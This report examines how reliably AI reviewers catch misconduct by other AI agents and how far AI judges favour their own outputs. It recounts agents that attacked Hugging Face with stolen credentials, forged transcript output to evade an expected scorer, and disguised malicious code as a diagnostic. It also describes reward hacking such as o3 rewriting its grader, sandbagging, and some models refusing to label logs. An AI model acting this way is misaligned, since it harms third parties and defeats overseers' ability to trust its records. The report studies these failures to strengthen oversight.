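During the attack, one agent used stolen credentials to submit malicious code to a private Hugging Face project and described the submission as a routine diagnostic. An analysis agent's account of this episode was substantially misleading because it didn't clearly say that the behaviour was malicious and deceptive. The investigators then had a second analysis agent review the case. It replied that the first might have made the behaviour sound worse than it was, because the attacking agent had obtained approval from the message board, which consisted of the other agents in the attack.

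The investigators did not think either analyst had lied. They thought GPT-5.6 Sol tended to adopt the perspective of whichever agent it was reading about. "I would say that the dominant thing was it was very credulous," Wijk said in The Indian Express' *After OpenAI's bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash*.

The episode also counts against asking the same model for a second opinion as a remedy. The second reviewer read the same persuasive material with the same weakness and ended up further from the truth than the first. Anthropic's monitors had a similar problem with Mythos 5. In both cases, though, the model reviewing the material and the main subject came from the same developer. A rival's model might have been less easily persuaded, but this investigation can't establish that because nearly all its analysis ran on OpenAI's models.

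The model's credulity matters most for the report's reassuring findings. A scan for attempts to deceive people found that agents rarely reasoned about avoiding detection by humans, and that the clearest cases were fairly weak. A model that accepts innocent explanations would produce this result whether or not it was true. The investigators say that the scan could have missed stronger examples, but that OpenAI's researchers had the same impression of the agents. This gives the finding some support, though it comes from the developer's employees.

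The same habit can also make agents look more impressive than they were. The agents often described their own results as breakthroughs, and an analyst that adopts their tone will pass it on. The investigators warn that the summaries may exaggerate how capable and well coordinated the agents were, and that this has probably influenced their own impressions. Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026) quotes Cotra's judgement that the incident felt "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover." She was better placed to judge than almost anybody, but her judgement may reflect the same exaggeration, because much of what she knew came through GPT-5.6 Sol.

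### Whether the analysts could have lied

The investigators had no protection against an analysis agent that tried to mislead them. They noticed no lies, but were not confident they would have detected any. They had particular reason to worry about GPT-5.6 Sol, because agents running on it had taken part in activity those agents knew was unwanted. The transcripts were also full of agents helping each other, and the investigators thought that reading them might make an analysis agent more inclined to help other agents too.

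Mother Jones reports that Greenblatt had no strong reason to think the agents would sabotage this investigation, but that he expects this will probably change with future models.

The content of the report gives some reassurance that GPT-5.6 Sol was not trying to protect the agents. It found hundreds of them attacking an outside company, nearly a hundred forging their records, and one after another deciding to continue despite knowing that the attack was outside their task. These findings are much stronger evidence against a wholesale cover-up than against small omissions, and a few missing passages about deceiving humans could change a reader's view of the incident.

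Ordinary dishonesty may be a more likely danger than agents protecting one another. METR's Frontier Risk Report, published in May 2026 and based on access to the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, documented 44 incidents in which agents knowingly acted against their users' intentions. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), agents on hard tasks routinely deceived people or overstepped their limits to finish the task or appear to have finished it. Outside artificial scenarios, METR knew of no agents that had done anything egregious to gain long-term power. On this evidence, an analysis agent given millions of tokens to read is more likely to claim falsely that it has read them all than to shield the agents it is studying. Either would damage the analysis, but an investigator can check for the false claim by asking about passages that a careful reader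 could not have missed.

### Forged and missing entries

The agents wrongly expected an automated scorer to read their transcripts and fail them if they had cheated, so they looked for ways to change what the transcripts would show. They found a way to make a transcript show that an agent had run one command when the computer had run another. At least 96 of the transcripts, roughly 7%, contain entries that agents forged this way. In one, the agent issued a command that should have returned "REAL", but the transcript shows "SPOOFTEST".

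All the forgeries the investigators found were small tests of this kind and easy to recognise, as tests are meant to be. An agent that used the method seriously would choose output that looked normal. METR argues that serious forgery is unlikely because tampering that erases its own traces is a large step from these tests, and one would expect to see some cases in between. This argument is reasonable, but it relies on searches by GPT-5.6 Sol, which overlooked some of the simple cases.

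A person who spent a year reading all 1,300 transcripts, instead of relying on AI analysts, would have seen the same forged output. Most of the transcripts also had gaps, partly because the agents' computing environments sometimes reset and wiped recent activity. The message board may not be intact either. By July 19, the day before OpenAI copied it, agents had gained administrator rights over a system that hosted it, which would have made it fairly easy to delete or edit messages. The investigators saw agents try this earlier and fail, and they think major changes are unlikely, but they did not have the transcripts from those last days.

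Written reasoning had misled the monitors of Mythos 5, but it was useful here. Agents in the OpenAI transcripts had forged results, and their reasoning often revealed the forgery, as when one remarked that the spoof had worked. They showed much less interest in disguising their reasoning, and a search for attempts to manipulate it found none. A reviewer who always ignores written reasoning would therefore have avoided being misled about Mythos 5 but missed evidence of forgery here.

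Records that the agents could not reach are the best protection against forged ones. The investigators relied on timelines from Hugging Face and OpenAI for many technical details of the attack. The transcripts match the date on which Hugging Face says it shut the agents out. Such comparisons can confirm events that left traces on someone else's computers, but not what an agent intended.

### Why the investigators used AI anyway

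Mother Jones reports that one of the investigators half-seriously called the project a "slop-vestigation". But the team defends its use of AI, saying a similar investigation without it would have been completely infeasible in the time available.

If the average transcript had two million tokens, the whole set would come to about two billion words. Someone reading 250 words a minute for 2,000 hours a year would need around 65 years to read it all. On the last visit, OpenAI let the investigators run up to 400 million tokens a minute through GPT-5.6 Sol, enough in principle to read everything once in under seven minutes. *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After 'Rogue AI' Incident* (Krishnan, 2026) reports that Chris Painter, METR's president, warned a Senate subcommittee on September 30 that agents act so fast and in such volume that detailed human supervision is often impossible.

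The investigators defend their use of AI analysis on grounds of speed and do not claim that it was as good as human work. They believe a reasonable researcher with similar instructions and enough time would have avoided most of the errors and written much more useful reports. They are also less confident in their understanding of this incident than of simpler ones that people can investigate by hand.

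But the defence also depends on the six-day limit, which OpenAI set. Three people could not have read everything however long they stayed, but with a few more weeks they could have read the neglected sweeps and checked the labels for motive. Just reading a thousand pages of analysis at two minutes a page takes one person more than 30 hours, not counting the time to check it. AI sped up producing findings much more than checking them, so the short visits hurt the checking most.

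The Frontier Risk Report had already pointed to the same weakness. In August, METR cited the report's finding that agents had significantly worse judgement and reliability than human experts. According to METR's summary, agents could complete software projects that would take experts days or weeks if progress was easy to verify, but did significantly worse when a task required strategic judgement or understanding an adversary. METR completed that study before GPT-5.6 Sol came out, so the problem persisted in the newer model.

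The Hugging Face work shows the same division. Estimating when actions happened was a programming task with a built-in test, and it went well. Deciding whether a bland description of malicious code is deceptive requires reasoning about an adversary's intentions, and two analysis agents in a row got it wrong. An investigation of misbehaving agents consists largely of such questions about intent.

Politicians have used the report for different purposes. Hawley cited its findings on the scale and coordination of the attack when he opened his inquiry. Mother Jones' *Don't be fooled—Congress isn't cracking down on OpenAI* (2026) reports that Representative Greg Casar reminded OpenAI that its hand-picked investigators could not rule out errors in their AI-assisted analysis, and that six days of supervised access is not public release. He has a point about access, because finding an analyst's error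 usually requires going back to the transcripts, which the investigators could not do after they left the building. Their report describes an agent that seemed ready to sacrifice its own task for the group. They added this example after leaving and could not confirm whether the agent went through with it, because the analysis agent's account was unclear on that point.

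## How accurately AI reviewers find misconduct in AI records

To measure a reviewer's recall, researchers need a set of transcripts that people have already read and labelled. The Hugging Face investigators did not have one. Researchers show the AI reviewer the transcripts without the labels, and it gives each one a suspicion score. They then flag every transcript that scores above a chosen threshold and compare the flags with the labels.

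A lower threshold catches more misconduct but also flags more harmless transcripts, so a recall figure means little without the false-positive rate at the same threshold. Researchers often set the threshold so that the reviewer flags 5% of the harmless transcripts, and measure its recall there. Some also report AUROC, which doesn't depend on the threshold. It is the probability that the reviewer scores a randomly chosen bad transcript higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect reviewer gets 1.

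### What a label can establish

Most of these tests concern reward hacking and sandbagging. *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026) describes reward hacking as getting the reward by subverting the measurement instead of doing the task. For instance, an agent asked to speed up a program might tamper with the clock that times it. Sandbagging means performing badly on purpose, as when a model hides a dangerous skill during a test.

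Someone with the transcript and the code can usually establish that an agent tampered with a clock, but it is much harder to show that an agent failed on purpose. *Misalignment classifiers* argues that intention is a property of the relationship between a transcript and the agent that produced it, not of the transcript itself. Two agents could give the same wrong answer, one by mistake and the other to hide what it can do. A reviewer with only the text, whether a person or an AI, would have to give both answers the same label and would be wrong about one of them.

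The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which evaluates AI models for the US government, avoids this problem by leaving the model's intention out of its definition of cheating. CAISI counts a solution as cheating if it violates what the evaluator meant the task to measure, whatever the model understood. These labels can show that a test score is inflated, which evaluators most need to know, but they are weak evidence that a model is dishonest.

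### METR's labelled transcripts

METR had been using AI reviewers in its evaluations without a good way to tell whether they worked. To address this, it created the *MALT dataset of natural and prompted behaviors* (2025), which contains 10,919 transcripts of 21 models working on software and research tasks.

METR found the reward hacking by searching existing runs for anomalous scores and suspicious keywords, with some help from AI classifiers. People then reviewed every case, which left 103 runs in which an agent had tried to get around a task's constraints. METR found no severe natural examples of sandbagging, so it created some by telling Claude 3.7 Sonnet to underperform without getting caught, then having another Claude model delete mentions of the instruction from the written reasoning. Reviewers also read 1,014 other runs and confirmed they were harmless.

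At a 5% false-positive rate, the best AI reviewers caught 87% of the reward hacking and 78% of the sandbagging. METR chose 5% because its staff could check about that many false alarms during an evaluation. The 87% figure is based on only 103 examples of reward hacking, so sampling error alone gives it a range of roughly 79% to 92%.

The way METR collected the examples matters more than the sampling error. The set excludes any hack that produced an ordinary score, contained none of the keywords and got past the classifiers, so missing such a hack doesn't lower a reviewer's measured recall. The 87% is recall among cases METR had already found, and recall among all cases is probably lower.

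Reviewers missed some obvious cases. In one run, an agent asked to speed up a program altered the clock so that the program seemed to take a thousandth of the time. The reviewer, OpenAI's o4-mini, gave the run a suspicion score of 0 and wrote that the agent had not manipulated any timers. o4-mini was not the best reviewer METR tested, but anyone who read only its explanation would have had no reason to check the code.

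The sandbagging result probably overstates the reviewers' accuracy. METR says that its prompted examples are often obvious, and hiding the written reasoning from the reviewers made them noticeably worse at finding sandbagging, though it made little difference for reward hacking. A model that sandbagged without writing out its plan would therefore be harder to catch. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), one team trained five models, some of which underperformed under certain conditions, and a second team could not reliably identify which ones did. Methods that relied only on the models' outputs failed because the sandbagging models imitated weaker ones too well.

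MALT also contains 8,229 runs that METR presumed harmless without reading them in full. METR expects about 6% of those labels to be wrong, so a perfect reviewer tested on these runs would appear to have a false-positive rate of about 6%. METR avoided this error by measuring accuracy only on runs that people had reviewed.

### The rerun with newer models

A year later, Hall and Thompson (2026) repeated the test in *How reliably can AI audit AI?* with two of METR's original reviewers, GPT-5 and GPT-5 nano, and with GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.8 Flash. At a 5% false-positive rate, the strongest reviewers caught nearly all the reward hacking and about 80% of the sandbagging. Every reviewer caught a run in which OpenAI's o3 had rewritten its grading function so that every submission would pass, and had explained this in its reasoning. The reviewers missed some trickier cases.

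OpenTools' *AI Auditors Catch Agent Misbehavior But Flood Reviewers With False Alarms*, a news summary of the experiment, reports recall of 98% for reward hacking and 71% to 81% for sandbagging. It attributes the 98% to GPT-5, which was also METR's strongest reviewer. If that is right, newer models do not explain the improvement on METR's 87%. METR published only about two-thirds of its transcripts, and the published ones may be easier to review. Recall on sandbagging hardly changed in a year in which models improved a great deal, possibly because some sandbagging leaves no sign in the transcript for a better reviewer to find.

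Hall and Thompson added a second dataset of risky actions that agents took while working for users. They conclude that it isn't feasible to catch nearly every case of misbehaviour with the models they tested, because false alarms increase as one tries to catch more. But they think the same models are extremely useful for estimating how common misbehaviour is.

### Unfamiliar records

Accuracy on one set of transcripts is a poor guide to accuracy on another. In *RH-Detect*, Quan, Opryshko and colleagues (2026) tested six off-the-shelf models on 5,021 examples from eleven public datasets. The best reached an AUROC of 0.96 overall. But the four strongest models with full results were 10.7 to 15.9 percentage points less accurate on MALT and TRACE, the two sets in which agents use tools over many steps, than on the other sources. Their recall was about 25 to 28 points lower. The sets differ in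 many ways, so the length and complexity of the transcripts may not be the cause. The study also left out every transcript longer than 32,000 tokens, and many from the Hugging Face attack were far longer.

The same study shows why a threshold set for one reviewer can't be reused for another. When every model flagged anything it scored above 50 out of 100, the false-positive rate was 2.2% for Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and 35.3% for GPT-5 Nano. An evaluator who changes reviewers has to set the threshold again using labelled transcripts.

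Honest failures are especially easy to confuse with reward hacking, because an agent's mistakes can also give it a better score than its work deserves. *Hacking or Just Failing?* (Kezendirane, 2026) studied this with a bookkeeping task where both are common. With one prompt, a small Llama model caught 13 of 14 attempts at manipulation but also flagged 20 of 35 honest failures. With a different prompt, it flagged no honest failures but caught only 4 attempts. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite did better, catching 9 attempts and flagging one honest failure. This suggests that a reviewer's false-positive rate depends partly on how often the analysed model fails, so a rate measured on a capable model may underestimate the rate on a less capable one.

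Kezendirane also tested a trick that none of the prompts mentioned. The agent was scored on the share of orders on its list that it had marked complete, and the trick was to raise this share by adding orders that were not part of the job and completing them. Gemini usually described this correctly but flagged none of 25 new examples, even when the prompt defined manipulation as any action that raised the score without real progress. The small Llama model flagged all 25, but its explanations described things that had not happened. The samples are small and come from one independent researcher, but they suggest that an AI reviewer can describe a transcript accurately and still fail to flag the misconduct in it. A program with two fixed rules caught every case of the tricks that were already known.

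### Open-ended investigations and refusals

*How good are slop-vestigators* tests how well AI models can work out what happened in an incident, which is harder than flagging a transcript. The records come from a wiki that OpenAI agents had used as a message board. The researchers took 38 findings from a human report on the incident, gave AI models the same records, and scored the models' reports on how many of the findings they covered and how well they summarised what happened.

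Claude Opus 5 did best, with an average score of 51.5%. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 48.6% with two hours to work and 29% with ten minutes. GPT-6 Astra, a newer model, scored 38.4%, partly because it was worse at choosing which findings to report. An AI grader produced these scores, and the researchers had already seen its marks when they checked them by hand, so small differences between models mean little. Still, a model that scores near 50% is far from being able to replace the human report.

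The figure for Opus 5 includes work by the older Opus 4.8, which took over partway through two of the three half-hour runs and all three two-hour runs. Claude Fable 5.1, which graded the finished reports, refused every request to investigate. Hall and Thompson similarly found that Fable 5 and Opus 5 both refused to label METR's logs. They suspect that a reworded prompt would have avoided the refusals, but they stayed close to METR's wording to keep the results comparable. The refusals may come from safeguards against misuse, like those that at first obstructed the Hugging Face investigation.

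Refusals can lower recall without anyone noticing. Suppose a reviewer catches 98% of the misconduct in the transcripts it reviews, but refuses to review one in ten of the transcripts that contain misconduct. If the software records a refusal as "nothing flagged", the actual recall is about 88%. The reviewer could also miss more of the worst cases, since a transcript of a cyberattack is more likely to trigger a safeguard than one about a faked test result. Evaluators should therefore publish the number of refusals next to recall, and say which model reviewed the transcript when one took over from another.

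### False alarms when misconduct is rare

When misconduct is rare, a reviewer with a 5% false-positive rate can flag more harmless transcripts than bad ones. If 1,000 of 100,000 transcripts contain misconduct, a reviewer with 80% recall flags 800 of them, along with 4,950 of the 99,000 harmless transcripts. Only about 14% of the flagged transcripts are then real cases. OpenTools reports a less extreme ratio from Hall and Thompson's experiment, with 3,000 false alarms for every 2,000 real catches.

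The same reviewer's flags are more likely to be correct when the model under review misbehaves often. IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’* reports cheating rates on one benchmark of 11% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 78% for Grok. Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* gives a range from 0.8% to 62.8% on another test. About two in three of the reviewer's flags would be correct at a rate of 11%, and nearly all of them at 78%.

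It is possible to estimate how common misconduct is without knowing which flags are real. The flagged share is made up of real cases that the reviewer caught and harmless transcripts that it flagged by mistake:

flagged share = prevalence × recall + (1 − prevalence) × false-positive rate

Solving for prevalence gives:

prevalence = (flagged share − false-positive rate) / (recall − false-positive rate)

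In the example, this is (0.0575 − 0.05) / (0.80 − 0.05), or 1%, the correct rate. But the calculation subtracts two nearly equal numbers, so a small error in the assumed false-positive rate makes the result badly wrong. The table shows the results when an evaluator assumes a false-positive rate of 5% but the true one is slightly different, with misconduct still at 1%.

| True false-positive rate | Transcripts flagged | Estimated prevalence |
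|---|---|---|
| 4% | 4,760 | −0.3% |
| 5% | 5,750 | 1.0% |
| 6% | 6,740 | 2.3% |

A negative prevalence is obviously wrong, but the 2.3% estimate is more dangerous because it looks plausible. Few evaluators know their false-positive rate this precisely. A rate of 5% measured on 1,014 harmless transcripts, the number METR reviewed by hand, has a margin of error of about 1.3 percentage points either way, and applying that rate to a different kind of record adds further uncertainty.

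Checking a random sample of the flags works better. If people read 200 of the 5,750 flags and find that 28 (14%) are real, they can multiply the flagged share by 14% and divide by the recall of 80%, which again gives about 1%. Sampling error leaves a range of roughly 0.6% to 1.4%. This method doesn't require the false-positive rate, but it does require the recall, and a recall taken from MALT may be too high.

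### What the error rates permit

Hall and Thompson's recommendation to use AI reviewers to estimate rates works well when misconduct is common. If 20% of transcripts contained misconduct, assuming a false-positive rate of 5% when the true rate was 4% would lower the estimate only from 20% to about 19%. When misconduct is rare, someone has to check the flagged transcripts, or there has to be other evidence that false alarms are very rare.

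For *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, Zhang (2026) and colleagues at Transluce, a research organisation, had an AI judge assess 8,600 real coding sessions. In the public part of the data, the judge found severe cases of agents weakening the review of their work in 1.9% of sessions, and severe cases of agents overselling their success in 1.8%. A false-positive rate of 1% would account for about half of each figure. However, the corresponding figures for Transluce's own sessions were 0.0% and 0.1%, so the judge's false-positive rate there must have been very low. If it was similar in the public data, most of the severe cases are real. According to the LessWrong version, the researchers also spot-checked severe cases and had GPT-5.6 Sol challenge them. These steps remove false alarms but don't find cases the judge missed, so the true rates could be higher.

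When an AI reviewer is used only to decide what people read first, many false alarms are acceptable as long as somebody has time to read them. CAISI deliberately began with "overzealous" reviewers and narrowed their criteria by checking what they flagged. It got fewer false alarms after telling the reviewers the intended solution to each task, and it combines the scores of several models. In some of the cases that CAISI found this way and confirmed by hand, OpenAI's o4-mini passed software tasks, 5 out of 498, with code written to satisfy the tests without properly fixing the problem. CAISI warns that its tool may have missed other cases.

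Developers have much less time to read transcripts than this approach requires. At the rate Mint reported for human review at Anthropic, about 50 transcripts a week, reviewing the 5,750 flags in the example would take more than two years. A second AI reviewer with the same error rates could cut the flags to about 890, 72% of them real, but only if it made its mistakes on different transcripts from the first. It would also lower overall recall from 80% to 64%.

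Clearing a model of misconduct is the most demanding use of an AI reviewer. Even a model that never misbehaved would produce 5,000 false alarms in 100,000 transcripts, all of which people would have to dismiss. Missed cases are a bigger obstacle. If a model misbehaved in ten transcripts, the cases would probably resemble each other, and a reviewer that didn't recognise the method could miss every one, as Gemini did with the padded lists. If the reviewer instead had an independent 80% chance of catching each case, it would miss all ten about once in ten million times. A clean review is therefore good evidence that a model does not often misbehave in ways the reviewer is known to recognise, but poor evidence that no serious incident took place. A reviewer with 80% recall would miss a single incident one time in five, and more often if it was of a new kind.

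## Whether models favour themselves, their relatives and their makers

A reviewer's overall error rate doesn't show whether its mistakes favour particular models. A reviewer that misses 20% of the misconduct in every model's transcripts will still put the models in roughly the right order. But if it misses 20% in a competitor's transcripts and 40% in its own, it can rank itself above a competitor that misbehaved less.

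A judge model shows self-preference when it scores its own outputs higher than their quality warrants, and family preference when it does the same for other models in its family. Developer bias depends on a text's subject rather than its author. A model with this bias would be more lenient towards its developer, or towards AI companies in general, when assessing an incident or a proposed law. Researchers have measured self-preference and family preference in some detail, but there is much less evidence on developer bias.

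### Separating bias from quality

*LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (Panickssery, Bowman and Feng, 2024) is a well-known early paper on self-preference. It reported that models comparing summaries of news articles favoured their own, and that this preference was correlated with an ability to recognise them.

The obvious objection is that a strong model that prefers its own answers may be right. If its answers really are better than a rival's in 70% of cases, a perfect judge would also choose them 70% of the time. Researchers therefore need to compare the judge's score with a score from people or from a verified solution, and then check whether unrelated judges make the same error:

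bias = (judge's score for its own answer − verified score) − (unrelated judges' average score for that answer − verified score)

Suppose physicians give an answer 6 out of 10, the model that wrote it gives it 8, and unrelated models give it 7.5. The model overrates its own answer by 2 points, but the unrelated models also overrate it by 1.5, perhaps because all the models score long answers too highly, so only the remaining 0.5 points count as self-preference.

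When all the models score the same answer, the verified score cancels out of this formula, so researchers can calculate the bias without knowing it. They still need the verified score to find out which model is mistaken, since the model that wrote the answer may be giving credit for a merit that the others miss. They also have to allow for judges that give every model high scores, for instance by comparing rankings instead of scores.

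### The case that self-preference is mostly uncertainty

Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, reran the experiments of four earlier papers, including the one by Panickssery and colleagues, with 16 models and nine datasets. They used only questions where the judge model's own answer was wrong or worse than the alternative, so that any vote for itself was undeserved. They then replaced the judge's answer with another model's answer that had lost to the same alternative, and had the judge vote again.

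If a judge model votes for its own bad answers 40% of the time and for other models' bad answers 36% of the time, only the extra 4 points are self-preference. The other 36 points come from its difficulty in telling good answers from bad ones, which is unsurprising on questions it got wrong itself. Roytburg and colleagues attribute an average of 89.6% of the measured self-preference to this difficulty. After they accounted for it, about half of the experiments no longer showed statistically significant self-preference.

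The original claim did especially badly on one set of news articles, where GPT-4 voted for its own inferior summaries 49% of the time but for other models' inferior summaries about 67% of the time. GPT-3.5 Turbo also voted for its own inferior summaries less often than for other models'. These results rest on 59 and 114 cases, and OpenAI's GPT-5 decided which summaries were inferior. The matching is also rough, because a summary that narrowly loses counts the same as a terrible one. GPT-4 may have voted for the other models' summaries more often because they were closer to winning. On the full set of tasks, though, two stricter ways of matching gave consistent results. One of them used only answers that made the same mistake as the judge's.

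The 89.6% reflects how badly the older measure overcounts self-preference. A judge that guesses at random votes for its own wrong answer half the time, and the older measure counts all 50 points as bias. The self-preference that remains after correcting for this can still be large. On a test of multiple-choice exam questions, Qwen2.5-72B voted for its own wrong answers 62% of the time, 19 points more than for other models' wrong answers. For Llama 3.3 70B, the excess was 23 points. Larger models tended to show more self-preference than smaller ones, and telling judges to reason step by step before voting did not reliably reduce it.

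The correction also changed which models looked biased. On programming tasks, Qwen2.5-72B had seemed one of the least biased judges, but it had the largest excess when compared with the control. An evaluator who used the older measure to choose a fair judge could have chosen the wrong one.

### The case that every judge favours itself

*The Judge Is Not Impartial* (Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models favour their own answers, using 620 questions from practising American physicians. Eight models, two each from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Qwen, answered the questions. Each model then ranked all eight answers to each question, in random order and without being told which model had written which. On average, a model ranked its own answer 1.22 places higher than the other seven models did. All eight favoured themselves, by between 0.32 and 2.94 places.

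The researchers also compared scores on a scale from 0 to 5 and counted how often each judge ranked its own answer above a rival's. The measures give sharply different results, as those for four of the judges show.

| Judge | Places higher than other judges put its answer | Points higher than other judges scored its answer | Rivals it ranked below its own answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 2.94 | 0.32 | 89.5% |
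| GPT-5.6 Terra | 2.22 | −0.75 | 93.7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.97 | 0.02 | 99.4% |
| Qwen 3.5 122B | 0.73 | 0.64 | 30.2% |

Opus 5 ranked its own answers above almost everything else. That ranking is largely deserved, because the other judges also considered its answers the best overall, placing them about second on average. Opus 5 therefore could not have moved them up by much more than one place, and its measured preference of 0.97 is close to the largest this test could have detected. Terra scored its own answers lower than other judges did but still ranked them near the top, presumably because it marks all answers harshly.

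A developer that tested Opus 5 by comparing raw scores would find a gap of 0.02 points and could truthfully report almost no self-preference. Readers of Anthropic's self-preference tests therefore need to know whether the tests compare scores or rankings.

GPT-5.6 Sol had the strongest preference for its own answers, ranking them about second on average, while the other judges ranked them between fourth and fifth. Sol also did most of the analysis of the Hugging Face attack, in which agents running on Sol had taken part. The result is a good reason to test whether Sol goes easy on such agents, but it doesn't show that Sol did so in that analysis, because ranking medical answers is a very different task from reading transcripts.

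Hiding the authors' names does little to prevent the bias. When Ansari and colleagues revealed the names, self-preference fell by only 0.09 places. Removing the scoring criteria also made little difference, and judges still favoured themselves by 1.26 places. The judges probably respond to something in the text, such as its style or the kind of evidence it cites. In simulated consultations with patients, the preference was about half as large, between 0.53 and 0.62 places, and didn't clearly depend on the length of the conversation.

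Koyama, Wada and colleagues (2026), in *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias*, also found that models favour their own writing, even when it is a single sentence. Twelve models captioned 4,500 images, then scored their own and one another's captions. All twelve favoured their own, even after the scores were adjusted for how generous each judge was and how good each model's captions were. The adjustment divides by the spread of the scores, which can make a tiny preference look large, so the result is better evidence of the direction of the bias than of its size.

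### Why the results differ

The medical study and the sanity check conflict less than their headline figures suggest. The 89.6% is a correction to a measure that Ansari and colleagues did not use for their main result. Their judges are also much newer and more capable than most of those in the sanity check, where larger models tended to show more self-preference. The correction varied by task, removing nearly all of the apparent bias in mathematics but only about 79% in general instruction-following and 68% on a test of truthfulness. Judging medical answers is more like the last two tasks than mathematics, because judges can reasonably differ over what makes a long answer good.

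Uncertainty could still explain part of the medical result. A judge that can't tell good answers from bad ones will, on average, place them all near the middle. This raises weak answers and lowers strong ones, so a poor judge whose own answers are weak will seem to favour itself. The two Qwen models fit this description, since their answers ranked last and their measured preferences were modest. Uncertainty cannot explain the results for Opus 5 and Terra, whose answers ranked well above the middle, or for Sol, whose answers the other judges placed close to the middle.

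Each outside judge also favours its own answer, which pushes the other seven down its ranking and makes every author appear to favour itself more than it does. If all eight judges favoured themselves equally, this effect would account for about one-eighth of the 1.22 places, leaving a lift of about 1.07.

The study shows that each judge ranks its own answers differently than the other judges do, but not which ranking is closer to the truth. Human judgement would help settle that, but the physicians' review of the medical answers is unfinished. Each model also answered each question only once, and each judge ranked the answers once, so it's unclear how much the figures would vary if the researchers repeated the experiment.

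### A test on safety judgements

An overseer more often has to decide whether a model's behaviour is acceptable than which of eight answers is best. Krishna-Kumar, Lau and colleagues (2026) studied this kind of judgement in *CAREBench*, a benchmark of 500 prompts that test whether models recognise risks to children. Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 rated the responses of several models, including their own. The researchers then used a regression to separate self-preference from two more ordinary explanations:

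log-odds of "unacceptable" = constant + judge effect + responder effect + β × same family

The judge effect measures how strict a judge is with everyone, and the responder effect measures how often a model's responses fail across all judges. "Same family" is 1 if the judge and the responder are from the same family and 0 otherwise. If Opus 4.6 is a strict judge and its own responses are usually safe, the judge and responder effects account for both. The coefficient β shows whether judges rate responses from their own family differently from what these effects predict.

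Krishna-Kumar and colleagues estimated β at −0.350 from 7,489 verdicts, which means that the odds of an "unacceptable" verdict were about 30% lower when the judge and responder were from the same family. A response with a 30% chance of being judged unacceptable by an unrelated model would have about a 23% chance with a judge from its own family. Although the researchers call this a family effect, the only same-family pairs in the regression are the three models judging themselves, so it measures self-preference. The estimate is also an average across the three models, and one could be much more lenient toward itself than another.

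Allowing for this bias did not change the order of the five models in the regression. Opus 4.6 did best and GPT-5.4 worst, and each differed from the nearest other model by more than twice the bias. The coefficient for GPT-5.4's responses, compared with those of Opus 4.6, was 1.834, about five times the bias. Gemini, Grok and Kimi had coefficients between 0.923 and 1.029. The differences among them were smaller than the bias, so their order is less certain.

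The same leniency could decide a close comparison between two models' transcripts. Suppose a reviewer has 80% recall and a 5% false-positive rate, and two models each misbehave in 10% of their transcripts. The reviewer flags 12.5% of the transcripts from an unrelated model. If its odds of flagging are 30% lower for its own transcripts, its recall there falls to about 74% and its false-positive rate to 3.6%, so it flags 10.6%. It therefore flags its own model about 15% less often, although both models misbehave equally often. The 30% figure comes from child-safety prompts and may not carry over exactly to transcripts of agents, but it gives an idea of the gaps that a biased reviewer could produce.

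### Family preference

To measure family preference separately from self-preference, researchers need judges that never score their own outputs. Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) used such judges in *Who Judges Matters*, with four families of openly available models: Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Yi. Each family compared answers from every pair of families, in both orders, for 9,312 judgements in total.

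A natural measure of a judge's bias is how much more often it picks its own family's answers than those of other families. Awuni and colleagues show that this measure mostly reflects the quality of the answers. It put the Qwen judge's bias at 16 percentage points and the Yi judge's at slightly below zero, but Qwen had written the strongest answers and Yi the weakest. The researchers therefore compared the win rate of a family's answers under its own judge with their win rate under the other three, counting a tie as half a win.

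| Family | Support from its own judge | Average support from the other judges | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma | 54.3% | 45.9% | 8.4 points |
| Qwen | 62.0% | 54.4% | 7.6 points |
| Yi | 49.7% | 42.1% | 7.6 points |
| Llama | 54.2% | 50.9% | 3.4 points |

The last column uses unrounded figures. Qwen and Yi have the same preference on this measure, and the four families average 6.7 points. Two researchers also labelled answers without knowing which model had written them. Using the 248 usable labels to control for quality hardly changed the estimated preference, so Qwen's judge was not simply better than the others at recognising Qwen's good answers. But the labels are noisy, since the two researchers agreed on only two-thirds of the comparisons.

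Familiarity may explain part of this preference. A language model assigns a probability to each word fragment in a text, and text from a judge's own family was about twice as predictable to it, per fragment, as text from other families. Adjusting for this difference reduced the preference by 61%. This does not prove that familiarity causes the preference, because something else could make the same text both predictable and appealing. But it fits the medical study's finding that hiding names barely helps, since a text can be familiar to a judge even when its author is hidden.

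Answer order affected the judges more than family preference did. In 55% of comparisons, a judge picked a different winner when the researchers swapped the order of the two answers. The researchers counted these cases as ties, which removes the effect of order but also hides any family preference in them, so the 6.7 points could be an underestimate. The models tested from all four families are also several generations behind those that developers now use for analysis.

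The evidence on newer models is harder to interpret. In the medical study, judges ranked their family's two answers 1.27 places higher than outside judges did. But each family had only two models, so one of those answers was always the judge's own, and the researchers could not tell whether judges favoured their relatives or only themselves. Koyama and colleagues found mutual preference within particular families of image models, and suggest that reused components and overlapping training data may be responsible.

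### Leaving out judges from the same developer

The simplest remedy is to drop any judge made by the same developer as the model being judged. Apartsin and Aperstein (2026) tried this in *CoEval*, a system that uses a panel of models to generate test questions and score the answers. No ranking changed, and no score moved by more than 0.016 on a scale from 0 to 1.

That is weak evidence that the exclusion is unnecessary. Two of the three ranked models came from OpenAI, so the exclusion removed the same judge for both. The third was a Llama model so much weaker that no plausible bias would have ranked it above them. On one of the tests, the three judges agreed on every answer, so removing one could not have changed the result. Apartsin and Aperstein used older models throughout.

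Awuni and colleagues found that the choice of judges mattered more. When one judge shared a family with one of the two candidates, 18.5% of outcomes differed from those of a panel with one judge from each family. Some of that difference comes from changing the panel in any way, since removing any one family from the balanced panel changed 2% to 13% of outcomes.

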